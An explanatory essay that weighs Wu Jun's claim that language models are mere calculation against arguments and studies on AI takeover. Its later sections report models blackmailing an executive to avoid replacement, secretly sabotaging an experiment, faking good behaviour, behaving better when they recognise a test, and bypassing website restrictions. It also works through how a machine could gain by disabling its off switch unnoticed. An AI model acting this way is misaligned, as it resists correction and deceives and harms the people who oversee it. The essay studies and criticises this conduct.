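# Wu Jun's case against fears of an AI takeover

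## Who Wu Jun is and where he has spoken about AI

Wu Jun (吴军) is a Chinese computer scientist, venture investor and author whose bestselling books explain technology to general readers in China. He spent most of his technical career working on software that handles human language, chiefly at Google, and was a vice president of the Chinese internet company Tencent for two years. Since ChatGPT appeared, he has told the public that programs like it are statistical calculation on a very large scale and that people should not fear them. Other researchers warn that AI could slip out of human control. Wu disagrees with them about whether a machine would need a will of its own before it could take power from people, and about whether working by statistics limits what a machine can do.

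### Career

Wu studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, according to Margins' author page, *吴军*. His Johns Hopkins degree was a doctorate, according to *The Advance of China's IT Market* (Chang, 2019), an interview with him for a Chinese business school.

His subject there was almost certainly the language model, the kind of program that ChatGPT later made famous. In 1999 a Jun Wu at the university's Center for Language and Speech Processing wrote a paper with Sanjeev Khudanpur on better language models for speech recognition. The place, period and field suggest that this is the same man. The standard model of the time guessed each word from the two words before it. *Combining Nonlocal, Syntactic and N-gram Dependencies in Language Modeling* added the grammatical structure of the sentence and the topic of the conversation, which made speech recognition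 more accurate. Three years later Wu and Khudanpur (2002) worked on scale in a small way, two decades before it became the main topic in AI. *Building a topic-dependent maximum entropy model for very large corpora* addressed the heavy computation that had until then confined such models to small collections of text.

Wu joined Google in 2002 and first worked on fighting search spam, the tricks website owners use to push their pages up the rankings. In *数学之美 系列十七 闪光的不一定是金子 谈谈搜索引擎作弊问题(Search Engine Anti-SPAM)* (Wu [吴], 2006), he recalls that a colleague, Matt Cutts, had started on the problem a few months earlier, and that the small team removed about half of the cheats within months. He also helped found Google's group for Chinese, Japanese and Korean search, in 2003 according to the biography published by SVIEF, a Silicon Valley forum. He was in charge of search, maps and search advertising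 at Tencent from 2010 to 2012, then returned to Google for two years to lead research on automatic question answering. SVIEF credits him with the world's first online service for answering complicated questions, but this claim should be treated with some caution because it comes from a speaker's biography.

In 2014, again according to SVIEF, he left Google and co-founded Amino Capital, a venture firm that has invested in more than 90 American start-ups. *Jun Wu*, a page in the business directory Zonebourse, also lists him as a founder, but the directory's entry for the firm gives the founding year as 2012 and names four other people as founders.

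Wu Jun is a common name, and English pages usually print it as Jun Wu. Two other people with that name could be confused with him because they work in or near technology or investing. One is Dr. Jun Wu, who founded the health-care investor Cenova Ventures in 2010 and has a separate Zonebourse page. The other is a former finance professional who blogs about business and technology and whom CogWorld's *Jun Wu* lists as a member of its think tank.

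Wu's career gives him a good deal of authority on the statistical treatment of language, because he built such systems and knows their history partly from the people who made it. He also has an insider's knowledge of search engines and question answering up to 2014. After that he worked mainly as an investor. The transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its successors, dates from 2017, and the biographies credit him with no part in building the large models that followed. They also list no research on consciousness or on whether people can keep control of capable AI systems, and the dispute depends on those subjects. He knows first-hand how a language model works, but his claims about what such a machine could never do, or what the public need not fear, have to be judged on his reasons rather than his career.

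### The terms of the dispute

A *language model* is a mathematical model that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and can produce text by choosing likely continuations. Wu has himself given one of the clearer popular accounts of it. In Wu (吴, 2006), *数学之美 系列一*, he starts from a practical problem. A program that recognises speech or translates has several candidate sentences and must pick the one that a person would accept as a sentence. His answer, which he credits to Fred Jelinek's group at IBM in the 1970s, is to pick the most probable one. The probability of a sentence is a product with one factor for each word. For the three-word sentence "machine translation works" it is:

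P(machine translation works) = P(machine) × P(translation | machine) × P(works | machine translation)

Each factor is the chance of a word given all the words before it. In a long sentence nobody can estimate the later factors directly, because most long strings of words occur once or never. The early models therefore made a drastic simplification and let each word depend only on the one before. The factors then come from counting:

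P(translation | machine) = (times "machine translation" occurs) ÷ (times "machine" occurs)

Suppose "machine" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "translation" follows it 30 times. The model gives "translation" a probability of 0.03 after "machine". Wu conceded that many people, including linguists, had doubted that such a simple model could handle language. He replied that Google's statistical translation system had come first in an American government evaluation the year before, far ahead of every system that relied on hand-written grammar rules.

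ChatGPT is also a language model in this sense, but it does not rely on counts. It uses a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to estimate the next word from thousands of earlier ones. Human reviewers' ratings of its answers further shape its behaviour. Nobody can inspect a network of that size and see why it ranked one word above another, as anyone could with a table of word pairs.

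*Machine intelligence* is a computer's ability to do tasks that need intelligence in people, whatever goes on inside it. *Consciousness* is having experiences, such as the pain a person feels from a toothache. A smoke alarm presumably has no experiences when it detects smoke. *Will* is having wants that no maker or user supplied.

Will is easy to confuse with *goal-directed behaviour*, which means choosing actions because they lead to some outcome, with or without consciousness. A chess program shows goal-directed behaviour when it sacrifices a bishop because doing so leads to checkmate. But the programmers supplied the aim of winning, so on this definition the program has no will.

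*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and people can no longer correct or stop them. It need not involve malice or robots, and the systems could have gained their power in any way.

### What people were afraid of

Two events brought these ideas to a mass audience. One was in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go has a far higher standing in East Asia than chess has in the West, and many experts had expected a machine to need another decade to win. The shock later faded, and *AI 进化史* ("The evolution of AI"), a lecture from Tsinghua University Press, tells a comforting story in which Go players copied the machine's moves, trained with it and entered a new golden age.

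The second event was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Mackenzie (2023) reported in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧* that many users felt ChatGPT had passed the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person, and had even made the test obsolete. Chinese companies reacted within weeks. According to slides by Hu (胡, 2023) for a lecture at Sichuan University's library, Baidu announced its own chatbot on 7 February, Alibaba confirmed the next day that it was testing one, and by the end of the month Tencent was reported to have a project team.

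In late March 2023, more than a thousand technology figures, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zhang (2023), in *What Should We Really Worry About Facing Large AI Models?*, lists the letter's concerns as misinformation, lost jobs and a civilisation that spirals out of control. An answer to one of these fears may not address the others. Showing that a chatbot will not take a good writer's job, for example, does not address the fear of a takeover.

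### Where Wu has discussed AI

Wu had a large readership well before this. From 2006 to 2010 he wrote for Google's official Chinese blog, with more than two million followers by Margins' count. In 2007 he began a second series there, on the rise and fall of technology companies. The blog's editor, introducing Wu (吴, 2007), *浪潮之巅第一章*, admitted some surprise that a research scientist had views about business. The series became a book, which event organisers still mention when they introduce him. His statements on AI and the ideas behind it are as follows.

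- **2006 onwards, *The Beauty of Mathematics* (《数学之美》).** These columns, later a book, explain the mathematics behind search, translation and speech recognition. The record is his own text, still on Google's blog, and it is the best there is for how he understands language models.
- **2016, *The Intelligent Era* (《智能时代》).** This book, which also has a later edition, sets out his view of data and machine intelligence for general readers. It too is his own text, but some of what circulates under its title is not. howard2005 (2021), in *吴军《智能时代》序言汉译英练习*, posted an English translation of a preface that refers to "Mr. Wu's book", so somebody else wrote it.
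- **Columns and courses on Dedao (得到).** Dedao is an app that sells columns and audio lessons. The words are his, but they are written for paying subscribers, and a free quotation may be a reader's copy or paraphrase.
- **3 April 2023, a livestream on ChatGPT.** Here he answered the public alarm directly. The accessible record consists of three English summaries, none of them a transcript.
- **January 2026, an interview at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas.** He made forecasts about AI there. As with any published interview, an editor stands between his speech and the page.
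- **11 July 2026, a lecture in Hainan.** He spoke at the provincial library on AI and the island's free-trade port, to about 300 people. The record is a press report.

Xinhua's report on Wu's talk in Hainan, *中国移动全球通大讲堂海南开讲 《浪潮之巅》作者吴军解码人工智能时代发展之机* (新华网, 2026), describes the event at length but does not quote him on AI. An arm of the news agency co-hosted the event, which may explain the report's warm tone. The best evidence of what he said comes from two audience members. One said that Wu had covered the limits of what large models can do. The other had long wondered whether AI would replace people, and left thinking it better to ask how to use AI to improve oneself. That fits what Wu had said before, but a listener's conclusion cannot be treated as his statement.

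The livestream matters most, but its record also needs the most care. All three summaries are on BestHub, a website for programmers that condenses and republishes other people's articles. They look machine-made, though the site does not say how it produces them. 21CTO's *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution* gives the date as 3 April, without a year. The year was probably 2023, since the subject was ChatGPT during its first wave of publicity in China.

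The summaries disagree on some facts. According to 21CTO, Wu recalled a 1990s language model with 6 million parameters that took 20 supercomputers three months to train. Programmer DD's *Why ChatGPT Sparks Panic and What Its Real Technical Foundations Are* gives the same training time and number of machines but only 2,000 parameters. Both put ChatGPT at about 200 billion parameters, which is about 33,000 times the first figure and 100 million times the second. The 6 million figure is much more plausible, since a 2,000-parameter model would not have taken 20 supercomputers three months to train even in the 1990s.

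dbaplus Community, in *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution*, sides with 21CTO on the 6 million. It then files "Why is the sky blue?" under simple factual questions, where 21CTO has it as an example of a complex one. Here 21CTO is probably right, because complicated questions were the subject of Wu's last project at Google. The two also differ over whether a comparison with the electricity use of 3,000 Teslas assumes 200,000 miles of driving per car or 200,000 kilometres.

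The summaries still have some value as evidence. All three trace ChatGPT back to Jelinek's group at IBM and describe it as a model of the probability of word sequences, which matches what Wu wrote under his own name in 2006. In Wu (吴, 2006), *数学之美 系列八*, a portrait of Jelinek, he says that he either witnessed the stories he tells or heard them from Jelinek himself, so he knew this history closely. The match with his signed writing is better evidence than the agreement among the three summaries, since they may all condense the same Chinese article.

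21CTO and Programmer DD explicitly include the advice not to fear ChatGPT, while dbaplus Community includes only a warning against reading too much into the hype. Only 21CTO includes the comparison of ChatGPT to a parrot, which may be Wu's or the summariser's.

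## Wu Jun's argument that AI is calculation and need not be feared

On the livestream of 3 April 2023, Wu made his case through a story, some history, two machine-written poems and a good deal of advice. To count against an AI takeover, the case also needs some steps that the summaries of the talk do not contain. With those added, the argument is:

1. People fear what they do not understand. (Stated.)
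2. ChatGPT is a language model, descended from the ones that Fred Jelinek's group built at IBM in the 1970s. (Stated.)
3. It outdoes its ancestors because it has more computing power, more text to learn from and better training. The mathematics underneath is the same. (Stated.)
4. It answers by recombining what people have already written, so it adds no knowledge of its own. (Stated.)
5. A calculation of this kind has no consciousness and no will. (Inferred.)
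6. A machine without a will cannot set out to take power from people. (Inferred.)
7. Any serious harm must therefore come from the people who build, own or use the machine. (Inferred.)
8. So people should treat it as a tool, get on with their work and beware of anyone who profits from hype. (Stated.)

"Stated" means that at least one summary of the livestream credits the point to Wu. The inferred steps are the simplest way to get from "it is calculation" to "it will not take over", and Wu might prefer different ones. But he needs either these steps or a substitute, because someone who fears a takeover could accept everything he states and still be afraid, since none of it concerns who controls the machines.

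### Fear and the eclipse

Wu compared ChatGPT to a lunar eclipse that Columbus used to frighten islanders in Jamaica. According to 21CTO, he told the story to show how people see a divine hand in whatever they cannot explain. Columbus ran his ships aground in Jamaica in 1503, and within months the islanders grew tired of feeding his crew. His almanac predicted an eclipse for 29 February 1504, so he told them that his god would darken the moon in anger. When the moon went dark, they brought him food. In Wu's view, people would lose their fear of AI if they understood the science, and he spent much of the talk explaining it.

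This is a fair account of much of the alarm in early 2023. Many people were seeing a fluent machine for the first time and knew nothing of the fifty years of clumsier ones before it. But something people fear out of ignorance can still be dangerous. The story also doesn't explain well why some experts shared the alarm. Yoshua Bengio, who helped bring neural networks into language modelling in the early 2000s, signed the open letter asking for a pause. The islanders also had reason to fear Columbus, who used knowledge they lacked to get what he wanted from them.

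Wu also argued that the excitement was out of proportion. All three summaries report him saying that ChatGPT was a hot topic in China when Americans had largely stopped discussing it. He compared it with two earlier crazes, blockchain (the shared ledger technology behind Bitcoin) and the metaverse (virtual worlds in which people were supposed to work and play). This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 less than three weeks before he spoke, and the open letter, from an American organisation, was less than two weeks old.

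### The descent from IBM

Wu's history of the language model is better supported. Jelinek's team built theirs for speech recognition, and researchers later found that the same kind of model could help with translation and question answering. The early versions used simple statistics and made many mistakes, so researchers added information about grammar, topic and meaning, which greatly increased the computation required. Wu's work at Johns Hopkins belongs to that stage. Later models used far more computing power and text, along with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

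Wu argued that ChatGPT's abilities were older than its fame. In 2014 Google's question-answering system, which came out of his last project there, could already explain briefly and correctly why the sky is blue. Wu had watched this ability develop for years, but a user who first saw it in 2023 might think that machines had just crossed some threshold.

21CTO is probably wrong that Jelinek coined the term "language model" in the early 1990s, since he and his IBM colleagues were using it in print by 1983. The wrong date does not affect the line of descent.

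The claim that nothing changed except scale and training needs more care, because "training" now includes more than it once did. In the 1990s, training a language model meant fitting it to text that people had written. Programmer DD notes that ChatGPT's training also involves human reviewers who judge its answers. OpenAI used those judgments for *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. Besides continuing text in a likely way, a model trained like this has learned to produce answers that people rate highly, which Jelinek's models never learned to do.

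### How a program writes a Tang poem

Wu's best teaching example was a pair of computer-written poems in the style of the Tang dynasty (618–907), the classical age of Chinese verse. The program took only a couple of days to make. According to 21CTO, it cut real Tang poems into short runs of neighbouring characters, called n-grams, and then put characters together in the most probable sequences. Each run was two or three characters long, according to dbaplus Community.

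The mathematics is that of Wu's 2006 column, with characters in place of words. The probability of a poem is a product of one factor per character, each conditional on everything before it. This *chain rule* is exact, and it holds for any text, whoever or whatever produced it. But a common Tang form has four lines of five characters, so the last factor is the chance of one character after a particular run of 19. That run almost certainly occurs in no other poem, so there is nothing to count. If the program looks only at the character immediately before, the probability of a poem made of the characters c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ becomes:

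P(c₁c₂…cₙ) ≈ P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × P(c₃ | c₂) × … × P(cₙ | cₙ₋₁)

The program can now get its factors by counting pairs, as the early word models did. Here is a toy example. The counts are invented for illustration and do not come from Wu or from any real collection. Suppose that 50 lines out of 10,000 begin with 明 (bright), and that the program has counted these pairs:

| Character | Times it occurs | Some characters that follow it |
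|---|---|---|
| 明 (bright) | 400 | 月 (moon) 240 times, 日 (sun) 80 times |
| 月 (moon) | 1,000 | 明 (bright) 300 times, 光 (light) 200 times |
| 日 (sun) | 800 | 光 (light) 80 times |

The program can now compare two ways of opening a line:

P(明月光) ≈ 50/10,000 × 240/400 × 200/1,000 = 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.0006

P(明日光) ≈ 50/10,000 × 80/400 × 80/800 = 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The program scores the first six times as high as the second. 明月光 means "bright moonlight" and comes from Li Bai's most famous line, which Chinese children learn by heart. The program got this result by division, and its only information about the moon was which characters appear next to the character for "moon".

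The program writes a line by doing the same thing one character at a time. dbaplus Community says it always takes the most probable next character, but with these counts 月 is the likeliest character after 明 and 明 the likeliest after 月, so the line would come out as 明月明月明, "bright moon bright moon bright". A programmer can avoid this by having the program draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that 光 follows 月 one time in five, or by having it look back two characters instead of one, since 明 will seldom follow the pair 明月. Wu's program presumably did something similar.

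Looking further back requires far more text. With 5,000 different characters there are 25 million possible pairs and 125 billion possible triples. The *Complete Tang Poems*, an imperial collection of the early eighteenth century, holds nearly 49,000 poems and roughly three million characters. Even if no triple occurred twice, the collection could supply at most about one in 40,000 of them. Most of the three-character phrases that a Tang poet might have written would get a probability of zero. Programmers compensate by assigning a little probability to combinations that never appeared in the program's data. A large part of the difference between ChatGPT and a table of counts is that a neural network handles such combinations far better, because it learns which words behave alike and can judge a new phrase by its resemblance to old ones.

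The poem's form makes much of the rest of the task easier. The program stops each line after five characters, and a list of rhyming characters is enough to end the second and fourth lines properly. Classical verse also leaves much unsaid, and a willing reader will supply a mood for almost any mention of the moon. Wu also attributed the machine's success with Tang poems to their fixed format, and he expected it to do well at weekly reports and financial articles for the same reason.

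The example answers the awe that people felt in 2023 very well. Anyone who follows the calculation can see that passable verse does not require a poet, so fluent writing is poor evidence of a mind. But the example does not show that a machine that writes fluently has no mind, or that every such machine works as simply as this one.

### Recombination and the parrot

The poems lead easily to the claim that ChatGPT only rearranges what it has read. 21CTO's summary compares ChatGPT to a parrot repeating what it has heard. The linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues had already called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. All three summaries include the broader idea that the machine is no substitute for original work.

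Wu used this idea mainly to predict whose jobs were at risk. He thought ChatGPT threatened people who repackage existing information, such as makers of derivative short videos and writers of low-quality online content. In his view, researchers and writers with something new to offer had little to worry about. By this standard, a well-paid professional who mostly rewords other people's reports would also be at risk.

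Wu's parrot comparison fits poorly with his poem example. A parrot repeats phrases it has heard, whereas the poem program writes lines that nobody has written before. If each character has ten plausible successors, one opening character leads to 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 different five-character lines, and very few of those will be in any book. Recombination does produce new text, so Wu must mean that it produces no new knowledge. That is a stronger claim, and counting character pairs doesn't support it. He was also speaking about the ChatGPT of early 2023, so the claim needs to be tested again on later systems.

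The parrot comparison doesn't show whether AI has a will either, because it is about where the words come from. A real parrot doesn't understand the words it repeats, but it wants food and company and may bite to get them.

### Tools, hype and who gains

Wu advised treating ChatGPT as a tool and continuing to work diligently. He also warned that ordinary users who chased the trend would mostly enrich others. Building a large model costs so much that few can afford it, so he expected the profits to go to those who sell computing power. He was right about the sellers, as Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, became the world's most valuable company in June 2024.

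He gave similar advice on a later livestream of more than four hours, according to a second-hand account by 刘 and 海盐 (2026), *吴军：AI时代，我们该有的10个清醒认知* ("Wu Jun: ten clear-headed insights we should have in the AI age"). In response to anxiety about AI, he said most people should begin by accepting their lot (认命), meaning they should give up the fantasy that AI will turn an ordinary person into a genius overnight. He said about 98% of children are ordinary, and parents should plan for that and teach good habits. He recommended Chinese, mathematics and natural science because they teach people to express themselves, reason and experiment. As an example of experimenting, he described how his daughter wanted to grow mushrooms on a tree stump in the garden. She drilled two holes rather than twenty, to see whether anything would come up before she drilled the rest.

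The account opens with a complaint about people who sell AI lessons under the slogan that anyone who does not learn will be eliminated. The complaint is the writers' own, but it matches what Wu said about opportunists in 2023. On both occasions he was mainly addressing the fear of being left behind, whether by losing a job or by raising a child who cannot compete. His advice about that fear is sensible, but it would be equally sensible if a takeover were likely.

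The warning about hype does not easily apply to people who fear a takeover. Someone who sells courses gains from panic, but the pause that the open letter's signatories wanted would have taken a good deal of business from sellers of computing power. Some signatories may have had commercial motives, and so may people who offer reassurance. Wu himself co-founded a venture firm that invests in technology and sells courses to the public. These possible motives do not settle whether fears of a takeover are justified.

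Calling ChatGPT a tool was a fair description of how people used it in April 2023, when it mostly answered their questions. But the word also suggests that people control what it does and can stop using it at any time. Those who warn of a takeover doubt that people will keep this control as AI becomes more capable, and advising people to treat AI as a tool does not guarantee that they will keep it.

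### Consciousness, will and control

None of the three summaries of the 2023 livestream mentions consciousness, will or machines taking control. There is no known first-hand statement by Wu on these subjects elsewhere, and no known Chinese transcript of the livestream from an established outlet. He may well have discussed them in a book or a paid course, but for now nobody can fairly quote him as saying that AI is harmless because it has no will.

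The same goes for the idea that the real danger lies with the people who build or own the machines. *The Intelligent Era* would be the natural place for it, but nothing in the accessible record confirms that it appears there. On the livestream he did blame people, criticizing opportunists who exploit a craze to take the public's money. That is a different claim from saying that the owners of AI might come to rule.

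Still, his account of the language model suggests an argument that AI has no will. Every quantity in the poem program is either a count or a probability calculated from counts, and no term in the formula stands for anything the program wants. If it writes "I long for home", it does so because Tang poets often wrote about longing for home, and it would write about hating home just as readily if they had. A bigger table only adds more counts. If ChatGPT is the same kind of thing on a far larger scale, then its pleas and threats are also only likely continuations, and there is nobody behind them who could want power.

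This is a good argument against reading a chatbot's words as confessions. It rules out a takeover only if we also assume that an AI couldn't end up taking power from people without wanting it for itself.

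## Whether an AI takeover would require a machine with a will

People who warn of a takeover think a machine might take power even if it did not want power for its own sake, because power helps with almost any job, including the jobs people give it. If so, a takeover would need only goal-directed behaviour, which chess programs already show, along with far more ability and a far better grasp of the world than those programs have.

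### From goals to power

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out the idea in a 2008 paper on what he called basic AI drives. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced it to an example about a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. He says his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic, but some people at his lectures have stood up and shouted at him over it.

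The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, even a silly one such as making as many paper clips as possible. He also named *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that capable agents with very different goals will have the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made the point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched off. Russell also compared people living with more intelligent machines to gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans.

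The most careful version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. Each assumes that the ones before it are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, using models of the world good enough to show what power over people would achieve.
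2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
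6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

None of the premises mentions consciousness. Carlsmith uses the term "strategic awareness", but he defines it by what a system can work out. A strategically aware system could predict the results of resisting a shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could, and would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo counts as a planner under his definitions but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks advanced AI might deserve moral concern, but he sets that question aside.

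Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also separates the risk of a takeover from the question of consciousness. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he said that AI may take over once it is smarter than people. Asked whether an AI that plans and remembers has an early form of consciousness, he replied that agency and consciousness were "best kept separate". Hinton is unusually willing to say that chatbots have subjective experience, so he had less reason than most to leave it out of his warning.

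### The machine and its switch

A small calculation shows how a machine could have a reason to disable its own off switch. Suppose a machine earns 1 point for each step it completes while switched on, up to 100 steps. After each step there is a 5% chance that somebody turns it off for good. It is certain to complete the first step, has a 0.95 chance of completing the second and a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of completing the third. Its expected score is therefore:

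1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 19.9

If the machine could remove the switch by spending five steps scoring nothing, it would then complete the other 95 steps and score 95. If somebody might still turn it off during those five steps, it would have a 77% chance of getting through them, and its expected score would be about 73.5. Either way, it would expect to score more by removing the switch than by leaving it in place, whether the points stood for chess games, paper clips or patients cured. This is true even though the machine gets no points for surviving and has no feelings about being off.

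The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of shutdown after each step were 0.1%, the machine's expected score would be 95.2 points if it left the switch alone, more than the 95 it would get by removing it. Its makers could also deduct 80 points for tampering, which would leave it with 15. But if they deduct points only when they notice the tampering, the machine scores best by tampering unnoticed. Russell has instead proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let someone turn it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

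The calculation also assumes a machine that works out its expected score and always picks the better option. Omohundro made the same assumption in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an article on his Self-Aware Systems website. His agent maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. He concluded that a harmless-looking chess robot would become "a killer out of the drive for self-protection". Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved that in many simple simulated worlds, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

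Wu could fairly reply that nobody has built an ideal optimiser. ChatGPT does not compare possible futures before it writes a word, and a theorem about perfect strategies may not apply to a network that has learned rough heuristics. This is a good reply to the claim that every capable machine must resist shutdown.

In Carlsmith's argument, a system only has to plan well enough, often enough, to find that people are in the way of its task and that it can do something about them. He does not assume that it maximises expected utility, plans all the time or keeps the same objectives. His version is more realistic than Omohundro's but less certain, and he admits that vague concepts of agency are among the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead. In 2021 he put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. So a person can accept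 the argument and still agree with Wu that a takeover will probably not happen, though a 10% chance of one would be a good reason to be afraid.

### How a text predictor comes to pursue outcomes

Unlike the chess robot, which starts with a goal, a language model first learns to continue text. If someone asks a model at this stage to repair a faulty program, it will write whatever usually follows such a request, which might be a good repair or the kind of generic advice people post online, such as restarting the computer.

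Reinforcement learning changes this. Suppose the model attempts the repair 100 times and an automatic test passes ten of the attempts. The training program gives those ten a score of 1 and the others 0. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the word choices in the ten become more likely and the word choices in the other ninety less likely. After many rounds on many tasks, most attempts pass. The training raises this quantity:

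average score = P(attempt 1) × score(attempt 1) + P(attempt 2) × score(attempt 2) + …

Each P is still a product with one factor per word, as in Wu's account of the language model. But the score depends on what happens when someone runs the program, so the training favours words that bring about a result, which the formula for Wu's Tang poems does not do. The change matters more when developers connect the model to a computer that carries out its commands and feeds back the results. The model can then try something and, if that fails, try something else, which is goal-directed behaviour by any ordinary standard.

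Training of this kind may also teach a different goal from the one the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a well-known example. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a computer game level, and the program learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it.

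Nobody gave the game program the aim of running to the right, which is a problem for the argument that calculation cannot produce a will. If a will is any aim that no maker or user intended, then ordinary calculation gave the program a very small one. The program presumably has no will if a will also requires consciousness, but it still misses the coin. The argument that machines are not dangerous because they have no will works only if "will" means an unintended aim when we ask what is dangerous and a conscious one when we ask what machines lack.

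A language model can pick up worse habits. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from the company's own training. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious actors and to fake good behaviour, although the tasks called for neither. The experiment shows that a bad habit learned on one kind of task can spread to others. It does not show how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers had told the model about the cheats beforehand.

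It is doubtful, though, that present models have goals stable enough for a takeover. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, suggests that models that seek reward mostly try to please whoever grades them and have no further plan. This aim might not carry over to everyday use, where there is often no clear grader. It is also hard to detect. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that when the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal.

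Wu's best reply is probably that a takeover would require many steps over a long time, perhaps by many copies of a model, and a system whose aims change with every request would struggle to carry it out. But a system can still do harm while pursuing an aim that lasts for only one task. Users can also supply a lasting aim, for example by telling an agent to run a business for a year. Companies want agents that can work for longer without help, and this reply will be weaker if they succeed in building them.

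### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of what models would do if people planned to replace them. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and would replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal.

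The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 79%. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict of goals. The Jerusalem Post reported that models also frequently disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm.

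One could object that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had left the model few other ways to protect its goal, and they put the affair and the deadline in the same small set of emails. The setup resembled the plot of a thriller, so it was easy to guess what was supposed to happen next.

Anthropic's researchers now think the models did something similar. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs, largely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's principles reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on examples of good conduct alone reduced the average rate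 of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the reasons for it reduced the rate to about 3%.

This explanation fits Wu's argument. If a language model recombines what people have written, one trained on decades of stories about treacherous computers will sometimes behave like a treacherous computer. The explanation also weakens the study as evidence for instrumental convergence, since the models may have been reproducing a plot from those stories rather than working out how to protect a goal. But whichever explanation is right, the executive would have received the threat if the email accounts had been real.

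Anthropic reports that its later models do much better on these tests, but a model may behave well because it recognises the test. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report that a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, often remarked that it was being tested. The company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

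A follow-up paper, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found new failures in simulated jobs. In one simulation, an AI research assistant objected to an experiment its team had decided to run. One of the twelve models secretly disabled the experiment in about half of its trials. Ten of the others never interfered in secret, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce failures, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday work.

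Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report from October, describes what Claude did on real websites, so the complaint about fictional companies does not apply to it. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data and web access, none of which its users intended. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

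A month earlier, after more serious security incidents, Anthropic had called Claude's willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task "recklessness". Such recklessness is much closer to the chess robot's behavior than to that of a machine with ambitions. The incidents also fell far short of a takeover, because Claude gained no lasting power and Anthropic could still cut it off.

### Opinion in China and the West

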